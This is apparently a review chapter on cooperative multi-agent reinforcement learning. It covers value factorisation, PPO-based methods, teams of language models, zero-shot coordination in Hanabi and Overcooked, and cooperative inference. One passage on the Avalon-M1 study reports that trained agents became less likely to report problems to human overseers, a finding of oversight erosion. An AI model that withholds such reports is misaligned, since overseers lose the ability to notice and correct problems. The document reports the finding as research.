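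At that point, either player who tries for the 11 alone causes a reward of −30. If A expects b₀ with probability p and b₁ otherwise, a₀ earns 41p − 30 on average, while the safe a₂ earns 6 − 6p. Trying a₀ makes sense only if p is above 36/47, or about 0.77. A has no reason to expect b₀ that often from a partner who has settled on b₁.

If each player instead judged an action by the best reward it has ever produced, a₀ and b₀ would both score 11 and the players would find the optimum. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) traces this idea to a proof from 2000 that learners who ignore bad results reach the optimal policy if the environment is deterministic and there is only one best joint action. With random rewards, such a learner can mistake a lucky result for a good action. Later methods either lower their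 estimates slowly after bad results or ignore bad results mainly at the start of training, when partners are still exploring.

Purely optimistic players can also fail when there is more than one best joint action. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, two joint actions earn 10, but the players are penalized if each chooses an action from a different pair. Purely optimistic players did badly because each found two actions equally attractive. Players who weighted each action's best result by the probability that their partner would match it reached an optimal equilibrium every time. Researchers still use the climbing game to test new methods, including *QSIM* (2026).

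### Learning together, acting apart

Agents that will act separately can still be trained together. In a simulator, the training program has access to the full state and every agent's observations. Centralised training with decentralised execution uses all this information during training but produces policies that each agent can run using only its own observations.

One could learn a single value, Q_tot, for every joint action. But five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and a table of joint values doesn't tell an agent what to do on its own. Value decomposition networks (VDN), from 2017, solve both problems by making the joint value a sum:

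Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

Each Qᵢ depends only on what agent i has observed and done. Training adjusts the sum to fit the team's rewards, which divides the credit among the agents without anyone specifying how. After training, each agent picks the action with its own highest Qᵢ, and together these choices maximise the sum. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this agreement between individual and joint maximisation the individual-global-max (IGM) condition.

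A sum can represent very few games. Suppose two agents receive 8 if both choose action B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. In a sum, the two entries on one diagonal must add up to the same total as the two on the other, but 0 + 8 is not 1 + 1. *QMIX* (2018) replaced the sum with any function that never falls when one agent's value rises:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

This condition, called monotonicity, still guarantees that the agents maximise Q_tot when each maximises its own value, and it allows the example with the 8. A mixing network combines the agents' values using non-negative weights, which a separate network sets from the full state. The agents need these two networks for training but not for acting.

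Monotonicity requires each agent to rank its actions the same way whatever the other does. The two cooking plans from the previous section violate this. The cooks earn 1 if they follow the same plan and 0 otherwise, so the person should prefer A if the helper follows A, and B if the helper follows B. One of the closest fits QMIX can find, by squared error, assigns 1 to the case where both follow A and 1/3 to every other case. This fit is wrong about plan B but does no harm, because both cooks choose A. The problem also often disappears if the agents take turns, because a helper who has seen the person take the meat can rank its own actions correctly.

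In other games the error is costly. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, show that QMIX can choose the wrong joint action even if it starts from the correct values. A table of the kind they discuss shows how:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 6 | −12 | −12 |
| a₂ | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If QMIX ranks a₁ and b₁ highest, it can represent the 6 exactly, but its estimates for the four −12s cannot be lower than those for the four zeros. The best fit sets all eight estimates to −6, for a total squared error of 288. If QMIX ranks a₁ and b₁ lowest, it can represent the zeros exactly, but its estimate for the 6 cannot be higher than those for the −12s. The best fit sets these five estimates to −8.4, for a total squared error of about 259. Since this error is smaller, the agents learn to choose a joint action worth 0 instead of the one worth 6.

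Weighted QMIX puts less weight on errors that don't affect which joint action is best. With suitable weights, the fit provably always selects the best joint action if the correct values are available. The practical algorithms, which have to learn those values, outperformed QMIX in a predator-prey game that QMIX could not solve.

### Policy gradients and the benchmarks

The main test of these methods has been the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). Each unit in a small battle is a separate agent that sees only its surroundings, and the team fights the game's built-in AI. In 2020 experiments by Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, QMIX learned faster and performed better than independent Q-learning, VDN and COMA, especially in harder battles and those with mixed unit types.

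Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly. They make actions more likely if the outcome was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how much a policy can change in one update, so it also limits how much the other agents' environment shifts. Its multi-agent version, MAPPO, gives each agent a policy based on that agent's own observations. During training, it also uses a critic, a network that predicts the team's return and can use the full state.

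Many researchers had assumed that PPO needed too much data to train teams, because it learns from fresh experience and discards the old. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021) tested it on SMAC, a simulated football game, Hanabi and simple particle worlds. With little tuning, PPO often matched or outperformed methods that reuse old data, in final results and in the amount of experience needed.

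In the climbing game, a central critic can learn that a₀ and b₀ together earn 11. This does not solve the game, because A's policy update still averages over everything B might do, so a₀ looks as bad as before. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this game to illustrate that a central critic and separate critics give the same update on average. Good benchmark results may partly reflect how seldom the tasks penalize an agent for trying its part of the best joint action alone.

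### Teams of language models

A team of language models working on a shared task is also a Dec-POMDP, in which the actions are messages, tool calls and pieces of work. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) uses this formulation with centralised training. Each agent can have its own weights, or a single model can play every role with different prompts. *Dr. MAS* (2026) covers both cases.

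Many of these projects start from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the spread of the rewards. Every word in an above-average attempt becomes more likely. In a team, this gives the agent that found the answer the same credit as one that contributed nothing. The overview *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes work in which unmodified GRPO was unstable with several agents, and calculating advantages separately for each agent made training converge again.

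Kimi K2.5 avoids the problem by training only the agent that hands out tasks and keeping its helpers fixed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash instead adds a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for delay to the team's reward. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) uses neither approach. One 120-billion-parameter model plays a chief executive and up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. Every word any of them writes gets the same advantage, based on the team's total reward. The researchers had some reason to expect this to work, since on StarCraft, independent PPO agents with shared weights had matched methods designed for credit assignment.

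Over 200 training steps, the mean score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, averaged over several team sizes. On a set of difficult mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% with eight specialists. The full team beat the single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and scored 3.6 points higher on average across all 16. The share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work also rose during training, from 40% to 67%.

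Much of the team's advantage comes from writing more. A single agent allowed to write as much as the whole team recovered about four fifths of the gain, and eight agents working independently did about as well when a selector picked one of their answers. The team mainly saved time, reaching similar scores in about a third of the time the single agent needed, by the researchers' estimate. Teams did not help on the coding benchmarks. Zarov and colleagues lacked the computing power to train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of training as a team.

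A single shared advantage was enough to improve a team of nine, but *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, an April 2026 study of credit signals, suggests that this gets harder as teams grow. With three agents, the shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as an individual credit signal, and the individual signal brought no improvement. With nine agents, a team trained on individual credit learned faster in 24 of 30 comparisons. Zarov and colleagues could average out much of the noise because each update used between 200 and 900 groups of 16 attempts. They doubt that the same approach alone would work for hundreds of agents.

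Other methods divide the credit more finely. Some projects use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages an agent's contribution over every order in which agents could have joined the team. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) rewards parts of a message separately, so a useful fact earns credit even if the same message repeats something everyone knows. At each turn, the model writes several candidate messages and learns from all of them, and one chosen at random continues the conversation. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) describes another method, AT-GRPO, which adds a reward for each role's own job, such as writing code that runs.

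Much larger teams already coordinate, partly through shared records. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours to reproduce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, starting from a list of intermediate statements and some lemmas that earlier agents had proved. The agents used a common database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. Attempts at an earlier version of the project had failed when agents lost track of what the others had done. The database gives the agents some of the common knowledge that a Dec-POMDP lacks, though it doesn't make every observation public.

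A team reward can also omit behavior that its designers want. As training progressed, Avalon-M1's agents almost always refused to take harmful actions, but they became less likely to report problems to human overseers in two of three test scenarios. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports, but they have not tested that explanation. The same model also filled every role, so its agents trained only with copies of themselves and may have learned habits that don't suit other partners.

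## Cooperating with partners one has not trained with

Agents that train together can settle on habits that only their own team understands. In the soup game, one pair of cooks might learn to always divide the work according to plan A, and another pair according to plan B. Both pairs earn the full reward, but a person from one pair would earn nothing with a helper from the other.

Each plan is a convention, meaning that it is one of several equally good ways to coordinate and works only if all partners follow it. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a convention also sustains itself. For example, once everyone drives on the left, nobody gains by driving on the right.

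Self-play scores can't reveal a clash of conventions, because every agent plays with copies of itself. Researchers therefore also measure cross-play, in which they pair agents from different training runs. The runs use the same method and differ only in details such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. If the agents score well with copies of themselves but badly with each other, they have probably learned different conventions.

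Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked how designers should train agents to cooperate with partners they haven't trained with. Suppose several companies build self-driving cars that will meet in traffic situations nobody has foreseen. The companies can't agree on what the cars should do in each situation, but they can agree in advance on a general training method. Choosing that method is the problem of zero-shot coordination, in which the agents get no chance to adapt to each other once they meet.

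Ad hoc teamwork, which Peter Stone and colleagues introduced in 2010, does not assume that teammates agreed on a training method. An agent has to work with its teammates whatever their origin, as when a robot joins an existing soccer team, and it can usually learn about them as they play. Working with a person is ad hoc teamwork, since nobody trained the person with an agreed method. Much of the research on zero-shot coordination rests on the hope that agents that can work with strangers trained the same way will also work better with people.

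### The lever game

Hu and colleagues use a game to explain the problem. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers simultaneously, without talking. If they pull the same lever, both receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine of the levers are indistinguishable and give a reward of 1, while the tenth gives 0.9.

Suppose two players each pull one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they choose the same one. Nine identical levers give a reward of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9. Players who could talk beforehand would agree on one of the nine. Strangers who both aim for 1 match with probability 1/9, so they earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 every time if both pulled the tenth lever, the only one that stands out.

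The right choice still depends on the stranger. Let q be the probability that the stranger pulls the 0.9 lever, and suppose that the stranger otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. The 0.9 lever then earns 0.9q on average, and any other lever earns (1 − q)/9:

| The stranger | q | Pulling the 0.9 lever earns | Pulling a lever that pays 1 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always aims for 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
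| Picks any of the ten at random | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Picks the lever that stands out half the time | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Always picks the lever that stands out | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

The 0.9 lever is the better choice when q exceeds about 0.11. Ordinary self-play never settles on it, because agents that train together can always earn more by agreeing on one of the other levers. The 0.9 lever therefore earns nothing with a partner trained by self-play, and the argument for choosing it depends on both designers having planned for partners their agents haven't trained with.

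People often solve such problems by choosing what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, options that stand out because of shared background knowledge. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both think of the same landmark. In zero-shot coordination, agents cannot use these cues and must rely on the structure of the game alone.

### Other-play

Other-play modifies self-play so that agents choose the 0.9 lever. It uses the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the states, actions and observations that leave all rewards and probabilities the same. For example, swapping two levers that give a reward of 1 is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not, because that changes the rewards.

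Before each training game, the program draws a random symmetry for each agent, and the agent sees and acts in its own relabelled version of the game. Ordinary reinforcement learning then improves the policy. Its objective is

average over symmetries φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where J is the team's expected return, π₁ is the first agent's policy and φ(π₂) is the second agent's policy after relabelling. An agent that always pulls "lever 3" now has a partner whose lever 3 could be any of the nine, so it earns 0.11. No relabelling moves the 0.9 lever, so agents that pull it earn 0.9.

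Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses other-play, the other's best choice is to use it too, and that no other stable pair of training methods yields a higher reward. The proof assumes that the players have no labels to coordinate on. In practice, the designers also have to supply the list of symmetries.

### Hanabi

The card game Hanabi became the main test of these ideas. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed it both for teams that train together and for ad hoc teams. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and together they must play cards in five colours, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or spends a shared token on a hint, which identifies all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game. Since hints are scarce, good teams use each one to convey more than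 its literal meaning.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method called SAD, using four network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other (cross-play). Training them to also predict which cards were playable raised the cross-play score to 17.65, and adding other-play as well raised it to 22.07. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) describes the game's symmetries as the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours.

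In another experiment, 20 members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of those games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. Teams in this experiment kept their points after losing their last life.

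The self-play agent in that study had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. A good cross-play score with such similar agents therefore did not guarantee success with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) tested whether agents would still cooperate if different teams had programmed the same method. In one game, Yokai, other-play agents from different implementations did about as well together as agents from different seeds. Different seeds may thus be a fair substitute for another company's version of the same method, but the result doesn't cover people, who don't use that method.

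Other-play also leaves some arbitrary conventions in place. One of the Hanabi agents used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. This convention works the same way when the colours are rearranged, so the training didn't discourage it.

### Learning without a code

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) separates what a signal guarantees from what partners may have agreed it means. If a player points out a green card, the rules guarantee that it is green, which is grounded information. If partners also take the signal to mean that the card is safe to play, they are relying on a convention.

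They illustrate their method with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch on a light with no penalty, take a penalty of 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can guess, which earns the pair 10 if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess for a reward of 0.5.

Self-play agents use the light as a code and earn 10 when paired with themselves. But separate training runs are about equally likely to choose "on means cat" and "on means dog", so in cross-play about half of the pairs earn 10 and the other half lose 10, for an average of about 0.

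Off-belief learning starts with a policy that acts at random. The agent interprets everything that has happened so far as if this random policy had done it, but expects all players to act well from now on. In the pet game, each of Alice's options then has a clear value:

- If Alice uses the light, Bob learns nothing, because a random player would switch it on equally often for either pet. A guess is worth 0 on average, so Bob declines and the pair earns 0.5.
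- If Alice ends the game, the pair earns 1.
- If Alice removes the barrier, Bob sees the pet and guesses correctly, so the pair earns 10 − 5 = 5.

Alice removes the barrier, and agents from separate runs earn 5 together. This result depends on the agent assuming randomness only about the past. If Alice also assumed that Bob would act at random from now on, she would expect to lose almost 5 on average by removing the barrier, so she would end the game instead.

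Hanabi has too many possible hands for this calculation, so the program instead trains a network to predict a player's own cards from the history, assuming all past moves were random. At each step it samples a hand from these predictions and simulates the next moves as if that hand were real. It then uses the result to update the estimated value of the action.

The result is a level-1 agent. Level 2 repeats the process with the level-1 policy in place of the random one, so a level-2 agent can infer, for example, that a partner who passes up an apparently good move has seen a problem with it. Each further level adds one step of this reasoning. The scores below are averages for two-player games, and a game in which the players lose all three lives scores zero. The last column uses an agent that imitates recorded human games.

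| Method | With itself | With other runs | With the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 shows that a team can score almost 21 points without any conventions. It scores slightly below other-play in cross-play but 5 points above it with the imitator. Level 4 makes up the shortfall and does better with every kind of partner in the table.

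Hu and colleagues proved that the result depends only on the starting policy and one setting that controls how much randomness the agent keeps. Separate runs should therefore arrive at the same policy. The proof covers only games in which players take turns. If the two cooks choose between plans A and B at the same moment, there are no earlier actions to interpret, and off-belief learning may settle on either plan.

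### Overcooked

Hanabi is mostly about hidden information. In Overcooked, a simplified version of a video game, both cooks see the entire kitchen, and the difficulty is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it, and both receive the same reward.

Carroll and colleagues recorded between 12 and 17 games between people in each of five kitchens. They split the data in two and trained an imitator on each half. They used one imitator as a training partner and the other as a stand-in for a person in tests. Self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the stand-in. Agents trained with the first imitator did far better with the stand-in than self-play agents did.

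A study with 60 people found a weaker version of the same pattern. Agents trained with an imitator scored higher than self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suspect the difference shrank because people adapt. In one cramped kitchen, self-play agents kept to a single route for delivering soup even if someone was in the way, and people learned to move. The stand-in couldn't learn this, so the simulation probably exaggerated how badly a rigid agent does with a person.

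Recording human play is expensive, so Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained partners for their agent instead, using a method they called fictitious co-play. They ran self-play 32 times and saved the agent from each run when it was untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then trained a new agent to work with all 96 of these fixed partners, which differed in convention across runs and in skill across the saved versions.

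The new agent and a stand-in for a human partner delivered 10.6 soups per game. When the agent was trained without the less skilled partners, the team delivered only 4.7, so training with partners who followed different conventions was not enough on its own. In a study with 114 people, the agent scored significantly higher than agents trained through self-play or with an imitator, and participants preferred it as a partner.

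Later work changed what these results seem to show. Carroll and colleagues had thought it unlikely that training with an imitator helped simply by exposing the agent to more situations. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation by also training the agent on situations that an unfamiliar partner might cause. They found that lack of exposure explained most failures with new partners, and concluded that the original game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. Their new version of the game includes tasks where broad exposure isn't enough, some of which require partners to develop a signal while they play.

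Conventions play some part when people cook. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested agents with 25 people, because people adapt in ways that are hard to simulate. In a ring-shaped kitchen, 2,349 of the 5,000 situations its main agent encountered had a more than 50% probability of fitting one particular convention. This agent had trained on a varied set of conventions, and it scored higher with its human partners than expert humans did.

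A person may also want something the game doesn't reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. A fictitious co-play agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. It had trained only with partners that pursued the game's reward. The proposed remedy is to include partners that have other preferences in training, which requires designers to anticipate what people might want.

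Training can also vary the kitchen instead of the partner. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that an agent able to work in any kitchen might have to learn general habits, which could be more like people's. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) introduced a generator that takes the walls from one of five standard kitchens and places the pots, plates and ingredients at random. A single graphics processor can run 10 million training steps per minute. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) generated 6,000 kitchens and tested agents in five new ones. Choosing training kitchens by the team's reward worked better than choosing them by estimates of how much the team could still improve. These tests again used a simulated human as the partner, so they don't show how real people would respond to the agent.

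### Stand-ins for people

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) present a more demanding test with simulated people in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They trained imitators on more than 147,000 Hanabi games from an online community. Pure imitation failed in unfamiliar situations, and two imitators playing together often lost all their lives. The researchers therefore improved the imitators with reinforcement learning, penalising them for moving too far from human play. The final two-player imitators predicted 63% of human moves and gave hints about as often as people did.

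Entrants may train on only 3,079 of the human games and must play 1,000 test games through a server, so that they can't tune their agents to the stand-ins. In the first two-player results, off-belief learning scored 21.04 without human data. Agents trained with an imitator built from the public games scored 19.41. Fictitious co-play and other-play each scored about 14, and pure imitation of the public games scored 2.12. The stand-ins averaged 22.76 when playing with each other.

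Off-belief learning's lead suggests that an agent can achieve most of what it needs to cooperate with unfamiliar partners by interpreting them cautiously. But Dizdarević and colleagues say the simulated partners that stand in for humans still need testing in games with real people, and Fukushima and Puphal give a specific reason to doubt the result.

Fukushima and Puphal measured how much players rely on conventions. For each card played, they used only the literal hints and the visible cards to calculate the probability of a mistake, then compared this with how often such plays failed. Level-1 off-belief agents failed 1.6 percentage points less often than predicted, close to what one would expect from players without conventions. The difference was 21.7 points for level-5 agents and 26.2 for people.

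People and level-5 agents had learned many of the same conventions. Both treated a colour hint as an instruction to play the card. But people also used a hint about one card to tell a partner to play another. In the clearest cases, the expected failure rate based on the literal information alone was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of the plays failed. Agents at every level rarely used such hints. Imitators trained on human games kept the conventions that people share with the agents but did not keep this one, so an agent could do well with an imitator without having learned an important part of how people play.

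The people in these games belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so they don't represent casual players. The measure also doesn't rank players by skill, since level-5 agents averaged 24.2 points and the people averaged 18.5.

### Language models as partners

Language models are trained on text about human conventions and can use the wording of a task as well as its structure. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 of them on Hanabi, in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with more than 23 for the best specialised programs and about 18 to 23 for experienced people. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

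Ramesh and colleagues also tested teams that mixed a stronger model with a weaker one. These teams scored between the teams made up of only the stronger model and those made up of only the weaker one, and their scores did not collapse as those of SAD agents did in cross-play. This is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of models.

DeepSeek-R1's score depends heavily on the test. In two-player games, it scored 14.2 with a copy of itself, but only 5.43 with the human stand-ins of Dizdarević and colleagues, or 9.91 if its prompt explained the players' conventions. Part of the difference comes from scoring. Ramesh and colleagues, who ran the games between copies, let teams keep their points after losing all their lives, while the games with the stand-ins counted as zero when this happened. The median score with the stand-ins was zero even with the conventions in the prompt. The results with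 the stand-ins also come from only 100 games.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on much simpler games to find out why coordination fails. In the pet game, most pairs of different models averaged well below the 5 points they could have earned by removing the barrier. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged having no good reason to prefer either code, then switched the light on to mean a cat, but GPT-5.2 decided that the natural meaning was a dog.

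Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the barrier, while several much more capable ones did not. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove it more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Telling models that their partner was a copy of themselves didn't help either. When told this, GPT-5.2 went from removing the barrier in about 75% of cases to about 5%, switching on the light instead, even though the models had no consistent code of their own to rely on.

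Wording can help models coordinate when it suggests only one answer. In another small game, models that independently wrote programs to play it matched A with 1 and C with 2, and coordinated almost perfectly. But wording can also favor a different choice than the rewards do. In a version of the lever game, one lever paid slightly more than the rest and another was marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs, though either rule would have worked if both models had followed it.

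Hayler and colleagues therefore borrowed the idea of a shared training method and gave all models the same written instructions to avoid any signal that an equivalent one could replace and any division of roles that the players could swap. With these instructions, the models consistently removed the barrier in the pet game. Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six of nine games, and GPT-5.2 in five.

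The same principles made the models too cautious in games that gave them time to develop a signal together. They kept taking the safe option, and Hayler and colleagues expect off-belief learning to do the same, because it disregards any meaning that partners establish during the game. People commonly establish such meanings as they play, but how to train agents to do so without assuming a convention their partner doesn't share is still an open problem.

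## Cooperative inference: teacher and learner reasoning about each other

Partners who have never trained together fail to coordinate when several codes would work equally well and nothing favours one of them. Cooperative inference can solve this when signals already have a literal meaning. Both partners start from that meaning, reason about how the other would use it, and arrive at a more precise code without agreeing on one beforehand.

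The philosopher Paul Grice gave the idea its best-known form in 1975. He argued that people in conversation expect each other to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say as much as is needed but no more. A listener can therefore infer more than the words literally mean. The sentence "some of the apples are red" is true even if all of them are, but a listener concludes that some are not, because a helpful speaker would otherwise have said "all".

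Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman applied this reasoning to teaching in 2008. In their teaching games, one person chooses examples of a concept and another infers it from them. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) sets out the full model and compares it with two simpler assumptions about where examples come from. Suppose someone is learning the word "cat" in a room with ten objects, two of them cats. Under weak sampling, the speaker picks any object at random and says whether it is a cat. Under strong sampling, the speaker picks one of the two cats at random. This already gives the learner reason to favour narrow meanings, because a broad one would make each example less likely. Under pedagogical sampling, the speaker picks the example that will help the learner most, which depends on what else the learner might think the word means.

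### The two equations

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, write the model as two linked equations:

P_L(h | D) = P_T(D | h) × P_L0(h) / P_L(D)

P_T(D | h) = P_L(h | D) × P_T0(D) / P_T(h)

Here h is a hypothesis the teacher might want to convey, and D is the data the teacher shows. The first equation is Bayes' rule for the learner. P_L(h | D) is the learner's belief in h after seeing D, P_L0(h) is the learner's prior belief in h, and P_T(D | h) is the probability that the teacher would show D to convey h. In the second equation, that probability is proportional to the learner's belief in h after seeing D times P_T0(D), the teacher's prior probability of choosing D. The denominators P_L(D) and P_T(h) only make the probabilities add up to 1.

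Each equation needs the answer to the other, so one solves them by starting from a guess and alternating. Suppose the person in the kitchen wants a sandwich or soup and can show the helper either bread or a tomato. Both meals need bread, but only the soup needs a tomato. The starting matrix, with data as rows and hypotheses as columns, is:

| | Sandwich | Soup |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | 1 | 1 |
| Tomato | 0 | 1 |

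If both priors are uniform, the helper divides each row by its sum, so bread leaves the two meals equally likely and a tomato means soup. The person then completes one round by dividing each column of the helper's matrix by its sum. Someone who wants a sandwich always shows bread, and someone who wants soup shows bread with probability 1/3 and a tomato with probability 2/3.

Yang and colleagues measure success by the transmission index, the average probability that the learner infers the intended hypothesis:

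TI = (1 / number of hypotheses) × Σ L(D, h) × T(D, h), summed over all D and h

L is the learner's matrix and T is the teacher's. After one round the index is ½ × (½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ + 1 × ⅔) = 2/3. In the next round, the helper allows for the fact that someone who wants soup would probably have shown a tomato, so bread now points to a sandwich. The person, expecting this, shows the tomato more often:

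| Round | Belief in sandwich after bread | Chance of showing a tomato for soup | Transmission index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cooperative index is the value of this index in the limit. Here it is 1, so the helper can treat bread as a sure sign of a sandwich, even though bread also goes into soup.

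The equations alone don't determine this code. Showing bread for soup and a tomato for a sandwich would also satisfy them, if the helper read the signals that way. Shafto and colleagues note that the equations generally have several solutions, and that specifying how the teacher initially selects data is enough to single one out. Here the literal meanings in the starting matrix select the code, so the teacher and learner don't have to agree on one beforehand.

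### When transmission can be perfect

With uniform priors, the calculation only divides each row by its sum and each column by its sum. For square matrices, this is called Sinkhorn scaling. It converges if the matrix has at least one positive diagonal, which is a set of positive entries with exactly one in each row and column. The learner's and the teacher's matrices then approach the same limit, in which every row and every column adds up to 1.

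Yang and colleagues proved that, for such matrices, the cooperative index is 1 if and only if the starting matrix has exactly one positive diagonal. Equivalently, one can reorder its rows and columns so that the main diagonal is positive and everything below it is zero. The kitchen matrix has one positive diagonal, which pairs bread with the sandwich and the tomato with soup. The opposite pairing is not a positive diagonal because the entry for tomato and sandwich is zero. Scaling keeps entries on a positive diagonal above zero and shrinks all others toward zero, so a single positive diagonal leaves one hypothesis for each piece of data.

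The light in the pet game from the previous section fails this condition. "On" and "off" are each equally consistent with a cat and a dog, so every entry is 1 and there are two positive diagonals. Scaling turns every entry into ½, where it stays, so the cooperative index is ½, no better than guessing. Cooperative inference can sharpen a difference in literal meaning, but like off-belief learning, it cannot create an arbitrary code.

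Even a small chance of error rules out perfect transmission. Suppose someone who wants a sandwich might reach for the tomato by mistake, so the zero becomes 1/16. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (2018) gives a shortcut for finding the limit, which is the only matrix that has rows and columns adding up to 1 and preserves the ratio between the products along the diagonals. That ratio starts at (1 × 1) / (1 × 1/16) = 16, so the limit has 0.8 on the main diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere, since 0.8² / 0.2² = 16. The cooperative index is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

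The mistake also makes the tomato weaker evidence. A helper who divided the row by its sum would assign soup a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94, but the limit gives 0.8. Uniform priors require the person to show both ingredients equally often across the two meals, which splits the remaining confusion evenly between bread and tomato.

Many statistical models have this problem. If a learner assumes normally distributed noise, every data set has nonzero probability under every hypothesis, so the matrix contains no zeros. Yang and colleagues tested several noise assumptions on a choice between a straight line and a curve, and only bounded noise allowed the index to reach 1.

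### How it differs from related models

An ordinary Bayesian learner uses the first equation with a fixed likelihood and doesn't account for why the teacher chose this example. Machine teaching changes only the teacher, who picks the data that will best lead a known learning algorithm to the right answer. The learner still doesn't take this selection into account.

In an example from Yang and colleagues, a learner has to find a threshold that is 1, 2 or 3. Numbers below the threshold are negative and the rest are positive. The teacher can only say that 0 is negative and name one of 1, 2 or 3 as positive. If 1 is positive, the threshold must be 1. If 2 is positive, it could be 1 or 2, and if 3 is positive, it could be any of the three. With the best example for each threshold, the learner gives the correct answer a probability of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 respectively, so machine teaching has a transmission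 index of 0.611, the average of the three. Cooperative inference reaches 1 because the matrix of examples and thresholds has exactly one positive diagonal. Unlike in machine teaching, a learner who is told that 3 is positive can reason that the teacher would have used a smaller number for a smaller threshold.

The rational speech act model applies this reasoning to language but usually stops after one or two steps. It starts with a literal listener who takes words at face value. A pragmatic speaker chooses words for that listener, and a pragmatic listener interprets the words as that speaker's choice. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) treats this model and machine teaching as approximations to the full iteration.

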